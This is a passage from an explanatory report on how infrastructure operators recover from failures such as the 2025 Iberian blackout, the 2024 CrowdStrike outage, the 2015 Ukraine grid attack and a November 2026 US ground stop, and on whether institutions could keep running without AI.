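Spain is larger and could rebuild several electrical islands at once, which explains some of the difference. It also had two neighbours whose grids were still running, while Portugal's only neighbour was Spain. Links between grids can spread a failure, as the network models of cascades assume, but they also let Spain draw power from its neighbours during the restart.

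Hospitals ran on generators, mobile phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran out, and rescuers evacuated tens of thousands of people from stranded trains. In Galicia, a couple and their son died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator they were running at home during the outage.

### One file, 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, the company sends small files describing what to look for. At 4:09 a.m. UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty one. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new file required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing 21st. Tests had not revealed the mismatch because earlier files had never used that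 item.

The outage was an almost pure common-cause failure. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks.

Withdrawing it did not help most computers that had already crashed. They crashed again whenever they started, usually before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode, delete the file and restart it. Encrypted computers also demanded a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. The time an organisation needed was roughly

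number of machines × time per machine ÷ number of technicians.

Delta's chief executive said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took 15 minutes, the work would total 10,000 hours, which is 20 hours for 500 technicians or 200 hours for 50. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the failure, that about 99% of its Windows software was running again.

Some services continued on paper in the meantime. Many family doctors in England lost access to EMIS, the system that holds their patients' records and appointments. The National Health Service told practices to use paper records and handwritten prescriptions, and told patients to telephone as usual. Practices could still see urgent cases, but more slowly and often without the patient's history.

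Other hospitals used their fallback only for patients who could not wait. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled all non-urgent operations and visits for the day but kept its emergency departments open. The university hospital of Schleswig-Holstein in Germany also cancelled planned operations and continued emergency care. These fallbacks protected urgent patients but could not support a normal day's work. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disrupted network services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe, though CrowdStrike disputed their methods. Such measurements can identify which services went offline but cannot establish whether patients were harmed.

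The Indian airline IndiGo checked passengers in and wrote boarding passes by hand. It still cancelled about 200 flights, but airport systems in India were working normally by the next morning. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered much sooner. One of its worst problems was that the system that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the number of changes. Delta blames CrowdStrike for its losses, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's technology and preparation.

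Boarding passes are easy to write by hand because each one is independent of the others. Three clerks who each take a minute per pass can check in 180 passengers in an hour. Crew scheduling is much harder because each pilot has to be in the right city, qualified for the aircraft and within the legal limit on working hours, and moving one pilot may leave another flight without a crew. A few dispatchers can work this out for a dozen flights, but not for thousands, so an airline may be unable to fly even with skilled staff and a sound paper procedure at every gate.

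### Ukrainian crews at the switches

The best evidence for manual fallback comes from a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, in which the hackers also tried to prevent recovery. On the afternoon of 23 December, they cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. American government investigators, and analysts from the SANS Institute and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructed the attack.

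The hackers had entered the companies' networks through infected email attachments, then spent months inside and stolen passwords for the control systems. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations while some operators watched the hackers move the cursors on their screens. They then overwrote the software in devices that carry commands to the substations, so that nobody could close the breakers remotely. They also wiped computers, cut backup power to control rooms, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the outage.

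The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. More than two months later, the companies' control centres were still not fully working, and staff had been running parts of the grid manually all that time. If the substations had lacked hand-operated switches, or if the companies had dismissed the crews who knew how to use them, restoring power could have taken weeks instead of hours.

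Restoring power was easier than in Spain for two reasons. The national transmission grid was still live, so crews only had to reconnect substations to it and didn't need a black start. There were also few substations, so ten crews would have had about three each to visit. The case shows that manual switches can defeat an attack on remote control, but not that the same crews could have rebuilt a dead grid.

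A later attack suggests how hackers might cause damage through manual recovery. In December 2016 malicious software cut off power to part of Kyiv, and staff restored it by hand in just over an hour. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents. Staff hurrying to reconnect the lines might then have damaged the equipment. That part of the attack failed because of a programming error, but crews still need a way to check that protective devices are working before they close a breaker.

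### The American ground stop of November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a technical problem that led it to stop departures nationwide, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The stop lasted about five hours. More than 18,000 flights were disrupted and 1.5 million passengers affected over three days, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

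NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began with maintenance. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a new communications device in El Dorado, Arkansas. When the technician returned on 13 November, an unnoticed fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the device from being set up properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line" and flooded the network with signals.

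The flood of messages reached 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic reported intermittent radar and communications on both their main and backup lines (Funk, 2026, *FAA leader to face Congress*). A backup line protects a centre if a digger cuts the main one, but it helps much less when the same flood reaches both.

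The companies dispute who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and has asked a manufacturer to change its software. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, says that the device worked exactly as the installer had configured it and that the requested software change concerns another company's router. Both accounts may describe part of the same failure. A forced installation can expose an existing incompatibility, and there had also been problems with another device installed in Texas a few weeks earlier.

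Many people suspected AI, because the FAA had just begun using a new AI system called SMART across the country. *Flights halted at airports across US* (Funk, 2026) reports that on the day of the failure, the Secretary of Homeland Security said investigators would look for a link. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that officials and SMART's designer, Air Space Intelligence, then denied any connection. Both have an interest in denying it, but their denial fits what investigators have since found. SMART analyses weather and schedules at one site near Washington and sends recommendations, which people pass on to controllers. Bedford and L3Harris describe a failure that started with a communications device in Arkansas and could have happened without SMART.

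A month before the ground stop, members of Congress asked for an audit of SMART because they feared it might give controllers false information or interfere with their decisions. Both concerns remain unresolved, and the ground stop is not evidence for or against either.

The main fallback was to halt departures. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) report in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* that aircraft already in the air landed safely using what the Transportation Secretary called "well-known procedures". Pilots train for lost communications, and American rules specify what route and altitude to fly if they cannot reach a controller. Aircraft on the ground could wait, so halting departures kept the number of people at risk small and falling. A hospital or a power grid cannot stop in this way. The halt delayed passengers, and although the network was unreliable for hours, airlines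 needed days to get aircraft and crews back to where the schedule required them.

### Why some recoveries took hours and others days

| Incident | What failed | How it spread | What people did by hand | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | One address record | Services that needed DynamoDB failed, then built up backlogs | Restored the record, limited requests, switched off automatic traffic changes | 2.6 hours for the address; 14.5 for most services |
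| Iberia, 2025 | Control of voltage | Plants disconnected one after another to protect themselves | Black start, block by block | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One file | All the machines received it directly | Repaired machines in person; used paper at clinics and airports | Hours to ten days |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of substations | Hackers opened the breakers one by one | Closed the breakers on site | 1 to 6 hours for power; months for the control systems |
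| US ground stop, 2026 | A communications network | A flood of messages reached main and backup lines | Stopped departures; landed aircraft by standard procedures | About 5 hours for departures; 3 days for schedules |

The size of a failure is a poor guide to how long recovery takes. Amazon lost one address record and needed more than 14 hours to recover, while Ukraine lost about 30 substations and needed six hours at most. Recovery time depends more on how many repairs people have to make and whether they can make them at the same time. Ukraine's crews could work on different substations in parallel. CrowdStrike's customers could also work in parallel, but they had thousands of times as many repairs to make. Grid operators in Spain and Portugal had to do many steps in a set order, so more people would not have shortened the job much.

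Recovery was also faster where the recovery tools did not depend on the system that had failed. A crew can drive to a substation and turn a handle without the control centre's computers. Amazon's engineers needed internal tools that the failure had disabled, and some of CrowdStrike's customers could not access their recovery keys. An organisation can find these dependencies in advance by listing everything a repair requires, including phones, passwords and door locks, and checking which would stop working in the same failure.

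Backlogs explain most of the longest delays. A broken service leaves behind expired leases, stranded aircraft and cancelled appointments, and these remain after someone has fixed the original fault. The backlog grows with the length of the outage, so an hour saved early can save several later. If a service normally runs at 90% of its capacity, it has only 10% to spare for catching up, and a two-hour stoppage takes

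2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 18 hours

to clear. At 60% of capacity, it takes three. Spare capacity therefore shortens recoveries even when it does nothing to prevent failures.

Skill mattered too, but these cases don't show how much. Ukraine's crews knew how to run their grid without remote control, and Amazon's engineers had no procedure for the kind of collapse they faced. The two groups' jobs were too different for a comparison to show how Ukraine's crews would have done after ten years of relying on automation. A drill in which the same staff do the same task at different times would be better evidence.

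### The failures nobody reports

Investigators and journalists write about failures that did a lot of damage. AWS promises a public report only when an incident has "broad and significant customer impact". TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that regional grid centres in Europe must investigate a blackout only if its severity rating meets a threshold, which the Iberian blackout's did. A fault that software repairs in two seconds normally appears in neither kind of report.

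If an automatic system handles 1,000 faults a year, repairs 998 and turns the other two into long outages, it succeeds 99.8% of the time, but someone who reads only the published reports will see just the two failures. The American ground stop has a similar background. Funk reports that, by officials' count, contractors had installed the same type of device at least 68 times before without trouble, and L3Harris says it has moved thousands of sites and connections from copper to fibre largely without interrupting service.

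The bias also affects the case for human operators. Investigators rarely study an operator who notices a strange reading and prevents a blackout, so the reports miss many successes of human judgement. They also include failures that people caused, such as the previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, which the FAA traced to contract workers who had deleted files by mistake.

To show how often automatic systems fail, operators would have to publish records of all their faults, including those that software fixed and those that staff caught in time. Most large operators probably keep these records already, since their engineers need them to find bugs.

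## Surveys, audits and drills: who could run without the system?

Operators rarely publish complete fault records, so outsiders judge their readiness mainly by surveying them or watching their drills. A survey can cover hundreds of institutions cheaply, while a drill measures the time people need to take over (T_m) for only one organisation on one day.

### Banks and their suppliers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 financial firms about AI for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, and 46% let agents act within preset rules. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish tasks with little supervision. No more than 9% expected to let agents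 make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. On these figures, most firms could probably switch off their agents and still make payments.

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems, but 53% of the systems that firms rated highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the firms' relationships with such providers. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found similar concentration worldwide, with three cloud providers serving more than 80% of the industry. The 628 organisations in that survey included 130 central banks and other regulators, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. Of the regulators, 46% used no cloud services, so some could keep working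 through a cloud failure that stopped the banks they supervise.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms answer the survey. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey in which only 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI, although the regulators' survey a year earlier had found 75% adoption in finance. Large firms adopt AI more than twice as often as small ones, and the regulators' sample probably contained more large firms.

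Few firms think they could easily replace a supplier. An analysis of financial firms' outsourcing registers, quoted in Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, found that about 82% of critical or important arrangements were difficult or impossible to substitute. Firms would also struggle to bring 95% of those back in-house. That leaves

0.82 × 0.95 ≈ 78%

of critical arrangements with no easy way out in either direction. The analysis covers outsourcing in general, not only AI, and "difficult" is the firm's own judgement. Meanwhile, reliance on suppliers is growing. The European Central Bank, or ECB, found that the share of banks' administrative spending that went on outside services rose from 6.8% to 7.2% in its data for the end of 2023.

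None of these percentages measures how many firms have switched off a supplier and kept operating. A firm that had tried this could give a number of days instead of answering "difficult".

### Hospitals and governments

In federal survey data published in 2025, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These programs estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. About four in five of the hospitals using them got at least some of them from the company that supplied their electronic patient records. A failure at that company could therefore remove both the warning that a patient is getting worse and the records a doctor would need to check that warning.

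The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. These figures measure how fast adoption is growing but not how much anyone depends on it, because a program that summarises letters counts the same as one that helps run an emergency service. Massachusetts asked its water utilities a more useful question, whether they could run entirely by hand, but the answers recorded only what managers believed.

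### What 386 experts expect

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina asked 386 technology experts broader questions in 2026. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports that 82% expect AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Of those surveyed, 56% expect AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions once it is that advanced. About half think people will be somewhat or very resilient to the change, while 45% think they will be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient.

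More than 200 of the experts also wrote essays. Many argued that individual grit will not be enough, and that governments, companies and schools must build resilience first, through measures such as independent safety audits, legal ways to contest an AI's decision, and areas of work reserved for people. An essay in *At a time when AI is fast becoming infrastructure* warns that "adaptation becomes dependency" where people have no alternatives. The policy analyst Adam Thierer disagreed with the gloomier respondents, and expects people to overcome the new challenges because they have coped with so many earlier ones.

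These opinions are much weaker evidence than a test. The experts chose to take part, and they were predicting how humanity in general would cope with loneliness, unemployment and the loss of shared facts as well as with technical failures. An operator can't use the 45% figure to estimate how long a pumping station would take to restart.

Surveying many experts doesn't solve this problem, because they read much of the same news and averaging their answers doesn't remove the errors they share. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is only 0.1, the average of 386 opinions is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones.

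One respondent, Greg Sherwin, suggested that people might practise much as software engineers do on "chaos engineering" days, when they deliberately cause trouble to find weaknesses in their systems.

### AI and the power supply need each other

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *Load-Bearing* on 3 December 2026 after a year of research. In it, Pendleton and colleagues compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton's team thinks the stakes are higher this time, because a faulty model at a bank may only send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, but one that controls a utility could cut off power or water.

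They also describe AI and infrastructure as dependent on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications, while the data centres that run it need electricity, water and telecommunications links.

This loop matters most when operators have to restart a dead grid. Suppose they plan the restart with software in a data centre that has 48 hours of generator fuel. If they restore the centre's power in 40 hours, the loop does no harm. If storm damage to the lines stretches the work to 60 hours, the crews must do the last 12 without the software. The operators can break the loop by keeping a simpler version of the software on a computer with its own batteries, or a restart plan on paper.

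Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to all branches of the federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They would take the practices that already make new technology less risky in critical systems and apply them to AI while operators are still installing it. In the article *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky is more specific about the systems that AI runs on. He wants them mapped, strengthened and stress-tested so that the failure of one component does not spread to the rest.

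The report's most urgent claim is that time is short, because once operators have built AI into their infrastructure, reversing course or fixing problems will become difficult and extremely expensive. This lock-in argument is convincing where the fallback is people and equipment that are easy to discard but slow to replace. It is weaker for detailed technical rules, because regulators who wait will know more about how the systems fail. Acting early therefore makes most sense for cheap measures that keep options open.

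The OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, also wants resilience to become a central aim of AI security policy. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The coalition represents companies in industrial security, so it has an interest in more spending on the subject.

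### Running for 72 hours without AI

Many policies promise that people will take over if AI fails. One proposal would turn this promise into a test by asking whether an institution could operate for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in the current week. For a chemical plant, the test has five main parts:

1. **Triggers.** The plant decides in advance what will make it switch the AI off or reduce it to giving advice. Corrupted sensor data would be one trigger, and pressure close to the emergency limit another. Operators could also act on a suspicion, for example when the AI's advice conflicts with what they see on the gauges.
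2. **Authority.** The operator at the console may switch the AI off without first consulting specialists. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off and whether to shut down the plant. Security staff investigate, but cannot veto an urgent safety decision.
3. **A target time.** People must have the plant stable within, say, 30 minutes, and then keep it within its safety and quality limits.
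4. **Remaining tools.** Staff know in advance what they lose when the AI goes off, such as its suggested settings and its sorting of alarms, and what still works, such as the ordinary control screens, hardwired alarms and written procedures.
5. **Staged return.** Engineers find the cause and check the data and the model before turning the AI back on. At first it only gives advice while people run the plant and compare their decisions with its suggestions.

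A clear rule about who could stop the AI would have helped at Yokkaichi, where operators kept telephoning to ask whether they were allowed to. The staged return guards against staff restoring a faulty system because they are tired, and it gives them some extra practice.

The proposal includes an exercise in which an AI has adjusted a high-pressure distillation column and sorted its alarms for three years. Managers credit the AI with higher output and fewer near misses. Then it starts to recommend more aggressive settings. The column begins to oscillate, alarms contradict one another, and the security team notices suspicious activity in the AI's software. Operators switch off the AI but leave the emergency shutdown system on.

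The operators expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but need considerably longer. Without the AI to sort them, the alarms become overwhelming. Newer staff don't know the normal manual settings, and one junior operator knows manual operation only from training slides. Coordination with neighbouring units also slows down.

This exercise is hypothetical, and the operators' difficulties are part of the scenario, so it is not evidence that real operators would have them. It is useful for showing what a plant should measure.

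A three-day drill can reveal problems that a short one would miss. Suppose a plant normally needs two operators at a time, but six when people do everything by hand, and it has eight qualified people. It could staff a two-hour drill, but a 72-hour drill with 12-hour shifts would require 12 people if nobody worked more than one shift a day.

Some losses last much longer than 72 hours. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, asks what would happen if a market crash put an AI supplier out of business overnight. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial systems, and advises operators to seek continuity guarantees from suppliers and keep the ability to work without AI. He also warns that many operators collect too little data to find the cause of a failure, so they could not judge whether it was safe to return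 to normal operation. Dragos reports that organisations with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Organisations that pay for thorough monitoring probably also have more skilled staff, so the monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

### What real drills have found

Grid operators in North America already take a similar but shorter test. They must have a plan for losing their main control centre and be able to move its work to a backup within two hours. Every year they must time the move and then run from the backup for at least two consecutive hours. The rule sets a maximum for T_m and makes operators measure it, which most rules about human oversight don't do. But the backup centre usually has much the same software as the main one, so the test doesn't show whether operators could work without that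 software.

The same operators must test each of their black-start generators, which can start without outside power, at least once every three years. Passing does not guarantee that a generator will work in a crisis. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, nine of the state's 13 primary black-start generators had trouble at some point, often because of the cold or a lack of fuel. Each had presumably passed its tests in better weather, when the others did not need the same gas.

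A harder exercise took place in November 2018 on Plum Island, off New York. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had utility crews spend a week trying to restart a small, isolated grid while a team of hackers attacked it. The hackers repeatedly set back the crews' work, as real attackers might. But the crews knew that something would go wrong, and they had researchers with new diagnostic tools beside them.

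In April 2019, the US Army cut the power at Fort Bragg in North Carolina for about 12 hours without warning to see how people would react. It later apologised to residents. Exercises on American bases have found generators that would not start and important equipment that nobody had connected to backup power. Staff could have found some of these faults by inspection, but people tend to check the connections they already know about.

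The Army's standard has been to supply critical missions for at least 14 days without outside energy or water, and the Pentagon reportedly ordered bases in 2026 to plan for 90 days without the grid. A base with 14 days of fuel would need six more deliveries of the same size to last 90 days. Planning for 90 days does not ensure that those deliveries would arrive, and a drill that long would be hard to run.

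Hospitals practise for computer failures by switching to paper. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched more than 80,000 patient-safety reports from American hospitals and found 76 about failures of electronic records. In 46% of those cases, staff had no procedure for working without the computers or did not follow the one they had. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the share across all failures is probably lower. Laboratory tests caused the most trouble, often because staff attached results to the wrong patient or delivered them late.

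In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack that damaged the databases of their main systems. It asked 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery, and supervisors visited those 28. The ECB concluded that the banks had response and recovery plans but that some banks needed to improve, including their understanding of how much they depended on outside technology suppliers. It did not publish recovery times for individual banks.

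British finance is preparing more exercises. In October 2026, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Financial authorities planned to practise coordinating in December during several simultaneous incidents involving the most capable AI models, and the Bank of England will include such models in its 2027 stress test. Simulations like these are good at revealing that two firms expect help from the same people, but they cannot show how long a database takes to restore unless somebody restores one during the exercise.

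Even a live drill gives limited evidence if the operator records only whether it passed. If a plant has passed n independent drills in a row, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record (at the 95% level) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A plant that has passed ten annual drills in a row could still have a failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 passes, that upper limit falls to about 10%. Drill times give more information than pass or fail results alone. If staff took 12, 15, 19 and 25 minutes in successive years, with a limit of 30, they passed every time but will probably fail soon.

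### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system is "high-risk" because its failure could endanger health or property, or seriously disrupt services. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act permits full automation, but designers must enable people to oversee the system. Where relevant, they must also build in limits that the system cannot override. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to do so.

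The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure systems. A private operator's system that was on the market before the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so many systems will be exempt.

The Act requires neither a maximum T_m nor a drill. An operator could comply by appointing a trained supervisor with a stop button, even if nobody on site knew how to run the plant after pressing it. Rules for particular industries come closer to testing whether staff know how to do this.

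| Rule | Applies from | What operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026; by 2 December 2027 under the Commission's proposal | Give competent people the means to oversee and stop the AI |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for finance | 17 January 2025 | Test continuity plans every year, including a switch to backup systems; have tested plans for leaving important suppliers |
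| UK operational resilience rules, for finance | 31 March 2025 | Set the longest tolerable disruption for each important service, and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios |
| North American grid standards | Already in force | Move to a backup control centre within two hours, and test this every year |
| Britain's electricity restoration standard | 31 December 2026 | Be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all demand within five days |

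The British financial rules come closest to comparing T_m with T_h, the time before serious harm begins. If a bank decides that customers can manage without payments for 24 hours, for example, it must show that it could restore them sooner. The bank sets the limit itself, so supervisors need to check that it has not chosen a long one to make the test easy. Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 regulators opened a consultation on cybersecurity guidance, which will explain existing duties without adding new ones.

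Outside finance, the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify essential operators in areas such as energy, health and water. Once notified, an operator has ten months to take measures to withstand and recover from disruptions, including finding alternative supply chains. The directive mentions exercises but doesn't specify how quickly people must be able to take over.

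### The cost of keeping people ready

Staffing one standby post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that is 4.2 people, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. If each person costs an employer $100,000 a year, the post costs $500,000 a year. A utility with 50,000 customers could cover that by charging each $10 a year, but a town with 700 customers would have to charge each more than $700.

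Small utilities can share a standby crew, which works well when failures happen one at a time. But if an attack like the one in Minnesota hit 20 towns that shared one crew, most of them would have to wait. Extending T_h with a larger water tank may be cheaper, since a tank requires no salary or refresher training.

Practice can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps after a loss of electricity, which the operators ran with important safety systems disabled. Practicing manual chemical dosing at a water plant exposes customers to a much smaller risk, because operators correct the dose more slowly than the automated system does.

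Whether live drills are worth this risk depends on how often the automatic system fails. Suppose that it fails r times a year, and that practice reduces the chance of missing the deadline by Δ. If a plant holds n live drills a year, each with a probability c of causing similar harm, the drills reduce harm overall when

r × Δ > n × c.

Suppose practice cuts the chance of missing the deadline from 20% to 5%, so Δ = 0.15, and one live drill in 1,000 goes badly wrong. If the system fails once a year, monthly drills prevent 0.15 harmful failures a year and cause 0.012, so they are worthwhile. If it fails only once in 50 years, monthly drills prevent 0.003 a year and cause 0.012. One drill a year would cause only 0.001, so it would prevent more harm than it caused, provided it kept staff equally well prepared. Very reliable systems therefore need more simulator training and fewer live drills. A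 live drill should start with the easiest part of the job, with the automatic system ready to take back control.

### A second automatic system

Even with practice, people cannot balance a power grid within milliseconds, so such tasks need an automatic fallback. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. One example is a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. It acts faster than a person and adds no staffing costs, and a fault in the AI cannot disable it.

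A second complete system that can keep the service running is more ambitious. Suppose that the main system is unavailable 1% of the time, and so is its backup. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time.

Engineers usually allow for shared causes with what they call the *beta factor* (β), the fraction of each system's failures that also disable the other. With an unavailability of p for each system, the chance that both are down is about

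βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 10%, the result is about 0.11%, roughly 11 times the figure for independent systems. Nearly all of it comes from shared failures, so making the two systems less alike would help much more than adding a third copy.

Having separate teams write the software helps less than one might expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases much more often than if their errors had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Two AI models with similar training data may well share errors for the same reason.

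People with hand tools have the advantage of working very differently from software. A bug cannot stop a crew from turning a valve, although a flood may stop both the crew and the software. People can also handle situations that the designers of the main and backup computer systems did not foresee. But they are slower than a backup computer, they get tired, and they lose skills they do not use. A backup computer keeps its programming while idle, though it may fail to start if nobody has tested or updated it.

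The two kinds of fallback can work in sequence. A simple automatic system takes over within seconds and keeps the service safe, perhaps at a reduced level. This lengthens T_h, giving people hours instead of minutes to work out what happened and take control. The arrangement is consistent with Bainbridge's remedies, which assign failures to machines or people according to how fast the failures develop. It is also the best value for a small water utility, since basic float switches cost little and a few hours of stored water gives its two operators time to reach the plant.

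Banks more often rely on a second supplier. PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing* reports that the ECB recommends measures such as using several providers for critical functions and storing backup data separately from the original systems. A second supplier protects a bank well if no other bank has to switch at the same time. But if three providers of equal size served the whole market and one failed, the other two would each need 50% more capacity to take on all its customers at once. A bank that tested its own switch when demand was low would not find out whether they had that capacity.
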